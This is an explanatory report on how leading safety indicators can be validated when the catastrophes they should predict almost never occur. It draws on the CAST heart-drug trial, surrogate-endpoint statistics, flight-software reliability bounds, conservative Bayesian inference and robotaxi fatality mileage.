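# Validating leading safety indicators when the outcomes they predict almost never occur

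## How a safety indicator is normally validated, and why rare outcomes prevent it

A leading indicator is a quantity measured before any harm occurs to judge how likely the harm is, while a lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. Doctors, airlines and the operators of chemical and nuclear plants have relied on leading indicators for decades. Companies that build advanced AI systems now use them too, often under the name "key risk indicator". A typical example is a score on a test of dangerous abilities. Validating a leading indicator means showing, with evidence, that it tracks the probability of the harm. The standard method is to check the indicator against harms that have occurred, but for catastrophes there are almost none to check it against.

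House fires can illustrate each term. Frayed wiring is a leading indicator, and the number of fires a town had last year is a lagging one. The outcome is the harm that the indicator should predict, such as a fire that destroys the house. Its base rate is how often houses in the town burn down, regardless of their wiring. A precursor is an event that would have led to the outcome if further failures had followed, such as a pan left on a lit stove overnight that boils dry but by luck doesn't start a fire. An intermediate outcome is a real but smaller harm used as a substitute for the large one, such as a kitchen fire that scorches a wall before somebody puts it out.

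### The ordinary test

The usual way to validate an indicator is to measure it in many cases, wait, and see whether the outcome is more common among those with high readings. Cardiologists did this with irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack (myocardial infarction), many patients have extra beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early. In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) took 24-hour heart recordings from 430 patients who had survived at least two weeks, and followed them for at least a year. Sixty-three died of heart disease within the year. About a quarter of the patients had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely to die as the rest.

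By those figures, the risk of death was roughly 27% among patients with high readings and 10% among the others. Most patients with high readings survived, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms followed by the outcome) was modest even though the indicator was informative. Frequent extra beats were associated with poor pumping and other risk factors, but Bigger and colleagues found that they still predicted death after allowing for those factors.

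This indicator is validated by the ordinary standard. The validation was possible because so many of the patients died, about 15% in a single year.

### How many outcomes the test uses up

Suppose half of a fleet of systems gives high readings on some indicator, half gives low ones, and both halves run for the same number of hours. If the indicator doesn't predict failure, each failure is equally likely to come from either half. If high-reading systems fail at twice the rate, two failures in three will come from the high half on average. Testing the indicator is then like distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three, with each failure counting as a toss. The main question is how many tosses this takes.

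By convention, statisticians accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference, in either direction, where none exists (5% two-sided significance), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The normal distribution turns these into the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of failures needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}} + 0.84\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}}{\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}}\right)^2 \approx 68.$$

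About 45 of the 68 should come from the high half. Medical researchers often use a slightly different calculation, Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies to a heart-failure trial:

$$D = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{p(1-p)\,(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

Here HR is the ratio between the two failure rates and p is the share of cases in one of the groups. With a ratio of 2 and equal groups, the formula gives 65, nearly the same answer.

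Both formulas depend on the number of failures, not on the number of systems or the hours they ran. A larger fleet therefore helps only if it produces failures faster. Years without failures put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but they do not help with the comparison. If the whole fleet has one failure a decade, collecting 68 failures takes 680 years, and the systems and the meaning of the readings would have to stay the same throughout.

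A stronger indicator needs less, a weaker one a good deal more:

| Failure rate of high readers, relative to low readers | Failures needed | Wait at one failure a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 194 | 1,940 years |
| 2 times | 68 | 680 years |
| 5 times | 15 | 150 years |
| 10 times | 9 | 90 years |

Even a flawless indicator, with every failure in the high-reading half, needs six failures to pass at the 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time. The table's assumption of an even split is also optimistic, since alarms usually pick out a minority of systems. If only a tenth of the systems give high readings, detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 180 failures by Schoenfeld's formula.

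Studies can record too few deaths even where deaths are fairly common. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival in nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examines a bodily measurement that might predict death from a cancer of the upper throat. The researchers assumed a ratio of 2.5, for which the formula gives 37 deaths, but recorded only 27 among 380 patients over five years of follow-up. By contrast, Bigger and colleagues, with a quarter of their patients in the high group and a ratio of 2.6, needed about 45 deaths and recorded 63.

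### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack had passed the usual tests for an indicator. They predicted death, the data included enough deaths to be convincing, and there was a plausible explanation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes that explanation. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. An extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also degenerate into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops circulation. Existing drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed to follow that they would save lives.

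The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, based on their effect on heart rhythm (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). Nobody had yet shown an effect on survival. Bigger and colleagues noted in 1982 that drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias, but that no definitive trial had tested whether this reduced deaths. A pilot study began that year, comparing four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. It was too small to reveal any effect on mortality, according to the trial registry run by the software company Veeva.

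The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the theory at full scale. Its investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had six or more extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while a portable recorder showed whether the extra beats subsided. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). A drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. This design favored the theory, because everyone in the comparison had extra beats that a drug could suppress.

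After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, the events the drugs should have prevented, occurred in 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The third drug in the trial, moricizine, went into a second phase that also ended early. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

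Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal complications were about as common with encainide or flecainide as with placebo. Anyone who tracked those events instead of deaths would have wrongly concluded that the two drugs were harmless.

The treated patients were safer according to the indicator, but they died at more than twice the rate of the others. One possible explanation is that the indicator and the harm have a common cause. Scarred heart muscle might produce both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the scar in place. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this problem and the "surrogate paradox" it can lead to. A common cause alone would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why deaths rose. The drugs must also have done harm in some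 way that the beat count did not capture, and the investigators did not know how when the trial ended.

The scope of the result is still disputed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended it too far, to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. The trial also did not overturn the 1982 finding, and extra beats may well have continued to predict death among patients who were not treated for them. The trouble came from acting on the indicator. An association observed while nobody intervenes shows what a reading means under those conditions, but people who adopt a safety indicator nearly always intend to intervene. A manager who sees a bad reading orders a fix, which may improve the reading more than it reduces the danger, or may create a new danger. Acting on an indicator can therefore break its link to the outcome, and no amount of passive observation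 can show beforehand whether it will.

### What it takes to trust a surrogate

Medicine has a name for a measurement that stands in for the outcome when someone judges a treatment: a surrogate endpoint. US law, as the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* cites it, describes a marker that is "not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit". A few months before the CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice had worked out what such a marker would have to do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice this comes down mainly to one condition. Write T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and X for the treatment. In the simplified form for a yes-or-no outcome, which Freedman, Graubard and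 Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, set out, the condition is

$$P(T=1 \mid S, X) = P(T=1 \mid S).$$

A surrogate must predict the outcome, as extra beats did. The second condition is that once the surrogate reading is known, the treatment must make no further difference to the risk. Two patients with the same number of extra beats must face the same chance of death, whether or not a drug produced that number. If this had been true in CAST, and risk rose with the number of beats, then a drug that lowered the number could only have reduced deaths. Deaths increased, so the second condition did not hold.

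Prentice's condition is demanding, and it holds only for a surrogate together with particular treatments, never for a surrogate in general. For example, blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to serve for drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates and pointed to a large prevention trial in which smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol all fell without the expected drop in deaths from heart disease.

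Testing the condition also takes far more outcomes than testing the simple correlation. Freedman and colleagues tried it on data from a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. There were 298 deaths from heart disease or heart attacks, 168 on placebo and 130 on the drug. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol level halved the drug's estimated effect, which suggests that lower cholesterol accounted for about half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. A surrogate that captures the whole effect would score 1, so the result is consistent with lower cholesterol explaining anything from 7% of the benefit to all of it.

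Freedman and colleagues concluded that the treatment effect must be at least four times its standard error to estimate with reasonable precision how much of it a surrogate explains. In the cholesterol trial it was just over twice. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of events, so a trial of the same drug would have needed a little over 1,000 events, which would take some 10,000 years at one event a decade. Even with that many events, the trial would have a good chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only about a one in four chance of showing that it explains three quarters.

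Later statisticians instead compared effects across many trials. For each trial they estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the true outcome, then check whether the first predicts the second. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* notes that each trial is therefore only one data point. Buyse and colleagues began with four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, using time until the disease progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four points were too few, so they split the two larger trials by hospital and got 50 units. The effect on progression accounted for about 94% of the variation in the effect on survival, based on 1,194 patients, of whom 952 had progressed or died. The benefit was small, though, because most patients died within a year of progression, and an indicator that close to the outcome gives little warning, even though it is easy to validate.

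The same method identified a poor surrogate in a trial on macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was patients' eyesight at six months, and the true outcome was their eyesight at a year. Although both used the same measurement, the surrogate accounted for only 69% of the variation between centres, which Buyse and colleagues judged too low to rely on.

Research on colon cancer comes closer to a proper forecast. In *Exploring and validating surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer*, Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) fitted the relation between relapse and survival on 18 trials with 20,898 patients, then used it to predict the results of Japanese trials not used in the fitting. About a third of the patients in the original trials relapsed within three years, and nine in ten of those died within five, so the fit drew on several thousand deaths. In all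 eight Japanese comparisons, the effect on survival fell within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide. The researchers calculated that a new treatment would have to cut the rate of relapse or death over three years by about 19% before anyone could predict any effect on five-year survival.

Few indicators are validated this way even in medicine. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) describes an analysis of one measure of kidney decline that covered 66 randomised trials and 186,312 participants. But an analysis reported by Emory University examined 37 surrogate markers that can support FDA approval of drugs for chronic diseases, and for 22 of them it found no published study pooling trials on the marker's link to patients' health. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites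 reviews that found more than half of drug approvals in the United States and Europe rest on surrogates. Researchers can still do the missing studies where there are many patients and deaths, but an industry that has never had the catastrophe it wants to predict has no cases to test an indicator against.

### What people use when outcomes are missing

Analysts who must still judge such systems use other evidence in place of outcomes. The simplest is a long record of failure-free operation, from which they calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that record, known as the zero-failure bound. This bound applies to the risk of the system as a whole and does not show whether a given indicator tracks that risk. Analysts can also use near misses, which are more common than catastrophes. Each near miss is informative to the extent that someone can estimate how likely the remaining defences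 were to fail as well. Sparse records from many similar systems can also be pooled, though the value of doing so depends on how similar the systems are.

Engineers can use a causal model to break the catastrophe into steps and give each step a probability. Good data may support some of these probabilities while the figure for the whole chain goes unchecked. Lesser harms can be counted directly and are often common enough to be useful, but they may not track the catastrophic outcome. In CAST, nonfatal complications stayed level while deaths more than doubled. Experts who know the system well will usually estimate a probability when asked, but if the event is rare enough, none of them has a track record of predicting it.

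## Flight-control software: what failure-free testing can prove

Airliners depend on software whose failure could cause a crash. Regulators look for the probability of such a failure to be about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a broader objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the objective equally among them allows 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

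At a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 0.1 chance of suffering at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The fleet would fly 100 million hours in total, or roughly nine hours a day for each aircraft. Since an airliner has many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini did not find the target unreasonable, but they questioned how anyone could know that a system had met it.

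Software fails when it receives a combination of inputs that its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out, and it will fail again whenever that combination recurs. We can still assign software a probability of failure, because nobody knows in advance which combinations will cause a failure or how often they will occur in flight.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails on each run with the same unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

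$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The "rule of three" says that after n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure per run is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure probability could still be as high as 1 in 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives an example in which it takes 4,602 clean runs to support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence.

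For software that runs continuously, the chance of surviving t hours at a failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt), and the same steps give λ ≈ 3/t. Supporting the aviation target at 95% confidence therefore takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Even this assumes that the test inputs arrive as they would in service, that the testers notice every failure, and that nobody changes the software.

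Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what such testing would involve. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. They calculated how long testers would wait to see the first:

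| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli noted that costs rarely allow testing more than ten copies. One failure is also weak evidence. Testers would need to see three failures to distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and about a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. Seeing three failures would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

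Faster computers have helped with this part of the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. But other doubts then limit what the tests can prove, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results detects every kind of failure. More runs won't reveal a kind of failure that the program can't detect.

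### Fixing faults and adding versions

Engineers fix faults as they find them, so the final program should be more reliable than its test record suggests. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how much more reliable. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment in which five fixes had cut a program's chance of failure from 98% to 0.08% per input. They extended the trend to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, assuming a very slow program that handles one input a minute. The program would reach that rate after engineers had removed 17 faults, but finding the last of these would take 22 billion test cases on average, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For the experiment's six programs, the testing time ranged from 19 to 66 years, and at more typical input rates it reached tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

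Testing finds the faults that cause the most failures first. The remaining faults are rarer and harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article describes a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. To be confident that it has not, engineers still have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

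Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. Suppose there are three versions, each failing once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about 3p² per run. At one run a second, the hourly figure is

$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 \times 3600 \approx 1.08 \times 10^{-8}.$$

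Three mediocre programs would therefore give a system that fails about once in 100 million hours, and testers could check each program's failure rate in a reasonable time. But this result holds only if the programs fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli estimate that the system's hourly failure probability could be as high as about 1 in 100. This is a rough upper bound that counts the system as failing whenever any one program does.

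Testing could establish independence only by measuring how often versions fail together, and these joint failures must be about as rare as system failures, which nobody can wait long enough to observe. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a given pair would fail together around once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still produce no joint failures. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would then underestimate the danger about 300-fold.

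Where joint failures are common enough to count, the evidence is against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007 per input, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so teams that never communicate will still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Extra versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests.

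Butler and Finelli concluded that an experiment can show that a model is wrong at ordinary failure rates but can't show that it is right at extremely low ones. This conclusion applies to safety indicators generally. A method that looks worse at measurable failure rates might even be the better one at rates too low to measure.

### Good practice as the indicator

Aviation regulators therefore rely on how developers build and check the software. The certification document that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 gives guidance on good practice but sets no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that existing methods of estimating them were not trustworthy enough. Regulators do not judge other aircraft equipment by numbers alone either. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) presents its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational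 judgement.

In this report's terms, careful development is a leading indicator of safe software. It plausibly reduces faults, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will bring the failure rate below a given number. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had not even gathered the data that would help, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false. Some of their critics agreed that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but concluded that regulators are therefore right to certify software without a demonstration. That may be the only workable policy, but it does not validate the indicator.

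### Why a strong conclusion needs a strong prior

Good practice and failure-free testing together should justify more confidence than either alone, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine them. An assessor expresses their belief about the failure rate before testing as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results to get the posterior.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an assessor who has no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this distribution gives

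$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without failure, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a given period, the assessor needs a failure-free record 19 times as long as that period.

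Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their blank prior was unrealistic, because real assessors have some idea of the failure rate. So they asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already believe that the chance is 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

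An assessor might have good reasons for such a prior, like a developer's success with earlier products. But until those reasons are validated, their uncertainty carries through the calculation to the conclusion.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another difficulty is that few experts can honestly supply a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, which adds assumptions that nobody holds. The curve's shape would hardly matter if the data contained enough failures to outweigh it, but it can strongly affect the answer when there are none.

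A group centred on City, University of London, which includes Littlewood, Strigini and Povyakalo, developed conservative Bayesian inference in response. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that gives the worst result of all those that fit these beliefs.

Bishop and colleagues took their problem from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

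The theorem shows when such reasoning is valid. Suppose the assessor's only stated belief is that the failure probability per demand is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with this puts probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and the remaining x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

$$x + y - xy.$$

The doubt x counts in full, so an assessor who uses a belief in 1 in 10,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 would have to be 99.91% confident in that belief. This is much more than "reasonably" confident.

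Testing improves matters quickly. A single success rules out certain failure, so after n clean demands the worst prior moves its doubt to some lower failure probability z. The theorem states that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

$$\max_{z \ge y}\; \frac{y(1-y)^n(1-x) + z(1-z)^n x}{(1-y)^n(1-x) + (1-z)^n x}.$$

Each term weights a possible failure probability by how likely it was beforehand and by how likely a system with that failure probability was to survive the test. If z is very high, the system would almost surely have failed by now. If z is close to y, it adds little danger. The worst value of z lies in between, where the system is dangerous but could easily have survived the test by luck.

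In the paper's example, the assessor is 99% confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000 (0.0005). Before testing, the lowest failure probability they can safely claim is 0.010495, or about 1 in 95. After 50 clean demands, this falls to 0.000573, and the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 50 demands. The same formula gives roughly 0.000504 after 1,000 clean demands.

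The figure never falls below 0.0005, however long the test goes on. The assessor has not said how their belief is spread below that level, so the worst prior puts all of it at 0.0005. The method therefore cannot support any target stricter than the bound the assessor stated at the start. The target for Sizewell B was modest, and later testing under realistic conditions supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. For complex flight software, the assessor would have to start with a defensible belief at the level of one in a billion, which conservative Bayesian inference does not provide.

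Even for targets within reach, the amount of testing needed depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated this for deaths caused by driverless cars. An assessor who began 90% confident in a much stricter target would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who began 10% confident would need 476 million.

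A "worst-case" prior can also mislead, because which prior is worst depends on the question. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a prior with a lot of weight on near-certain failure looks pessimistic, yet after a few successes it makes the system look almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another may end up too optimistic.

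### Betting on perfection

One kind of prior belief can support a lower failure rate than testing alone can demonstrate, and that is the belief that the software may contain no dangerous faults at all. This is different from claiming that a faulty program fails extremely rarely. An engineer might reasonably believe that a simple, thoroughly checked program is completely correct, yet have no basis for choosing between a rate of one failure in a million hours and one in a billion.

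If the probability of perfection is P, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least P, however long the system operates. Strigini and Povyakalo applied this to aircraft. The aviation rule's wording requires that catastrophic failures not be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. They argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy this wording. That standard is comparable to the numerical target, which also leaves about a 10% chance of a failure over the life of a large fleet.

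The 10% risk from a failure rate of one per billion hours is easier to accept, though, than a 10% chance that the program is faulty. The first risk is spread over decades, while the second is concentrated in the case where the program has a fault, which might cause a crash on one flight in a hundred. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that regulators and the public would want evidence against such a fault, but that evidence could be far weaker than a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

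Clean operation supplies some of it. After n demands without failure, the chance of surviving m more is at least

$$\min_{q}\; \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n}},$$

where q is the failure probability if the software is faulty. The assessor doesn't have to estimate q, because the formula takes the worst value. With even odds of perfection and a year of clean operation, the chance of another clean year with the same amount of use is at least 83%. With P at 90%, it is 97%.

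### Staged operation

Companies often introduce a risky system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses the formula to work out when this is justified. The paper is about autonomous vehicles, but the mathematics applies equally to an aircraft type entering service. At each stage the operator needs only enough confidence in the next stretch of operation, rather than proof of a tiny failure rate. If that stretch passes safely, it becomes evidence for a longer one.

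With a 90% prior probability of perfection, a clean record supports about 94% confidence in a future period five times as long. An operator with a fixed fleet could therefore run it for two months and then have that confidence in the next ten. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the multiple of five shrinks to

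$$\sqrt{5+1} - 1 \approx 1.45.$$

A year without mishap then covers about the next year and a half. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it stays constant, but if it suddenly doubles after five mishap-free years, those five years cover only the next 5.8 years instead of 7.2.

The results are much weaker without a strong prior belief that the software is perfect. At roughly the same level of confidence, an assessor who thinks perfection is only 50% likely can predict failure-free operation for a fifth of the length of the past record, or about ten weeks after a clean year. Bishop and colleagues consider a high probability of perfection plausible for simple safety monitors, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but generally not for complex control functions that depend on machine learning. For those, they suggest that developers might instead show that the failure probability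 is very probably below some tiny bound. The argument then works only over periods short enough that a failure probability at that bound adds negligible risk.

The argument from failure-free operation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If an update certainly makes the system no worse, the old record still counts in full. Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens when this is uncertain, for a system whose record was just long enough to support its target. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs additional failure-free operation equal to more than a quarter of the old record. At 80%, it needs about two and a half times the old record. This is more than the original version needed, because the assessor had a strong prior about the original but believes only that the new version is probably no worse.

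### When a failure does occur

A single mishap invalidates the bootstrapping argument, because it proves that the software was not perfect and the assessor has stated no other belief to reason from. Bishop and colleagues defend this consequence for early operation, when an accident would be cause for serious concern. But even an acceptably safe system will eventually fail if enough copies run for long enough.

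Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the worst-case calculation to records that include failures. Their theorem lets the assessor divide the possible failure probabilities into several ranges and state a belief about each. In one example, the assessor wants to show a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. A more cautious assessor, who assigns the same probability to each of three ranges as the first does (divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000) but assumes nothing about how it is spread within them, needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the first assessor's assumptions about the spread within each range.

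If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. These figures assume that fixing the fault did not make the software more reliable. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright which shows that keeping the failure in the record is more conservative than discarding the record and starting again after the repair.

Under some assessors' beliefs, no amount of testing after a failure can establish the 99% claim. Suppose the cautious assessor had drawn the upper dividing line at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. After one failure, even an endless run of failure-free tests could not rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand, at which the software has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands without failing.

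Salako and Muhammad still think ultra-high reliability is often infeasible to demonstrate. Their theorem also assumes that each demand is independent of the last, and they cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Such departures are likely in flight, because each second's inputs closely resemble the previous second's.

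## Driverless cars: from near-collisions and minor crashes to deaths

Cars crash often enough to provide some of the evidence that is missing for flight software. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people and caused 2.3 million reported injuries over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives the rates as 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet will therefore have many injuries to count while its deaths are still too few to compare. Near-collisions are even more common than injuries. How much these more frequent events reveal about deaths depends on whether they have the same causes.

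### The mileage needed to say anything about deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driving, counting each mile as one run. The death rate for human drivers is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so a fleet would need to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

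When Kalra and Paddock wrote their study, Google's self-driving project had driven 1.3 million miles. The project is now the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars cover the hundred-car fleet's annual mileage in less than six weeks. As of September 2026, Waymo had reported driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That total is about 1% short of the 275 million. Waymo (2026) reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week, which would bring the total to roughly 360 million by early December.

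The 275 million miles had to be free of deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counted two in the fleet's first 127 million miles and noted that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then struck the rider and drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, so there may be others.

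Each death raises the mileage needed. With k deaths in m miles, the highest death rate λ still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda m}(\lambda m)^i}{i!} = 0.05.$$

Setting λ to the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives the distance a fleet must have driven:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
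|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is below the rate for human drivers, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3. If there were three deaths in 360 million miles, the upper limit would still be about 2.2.

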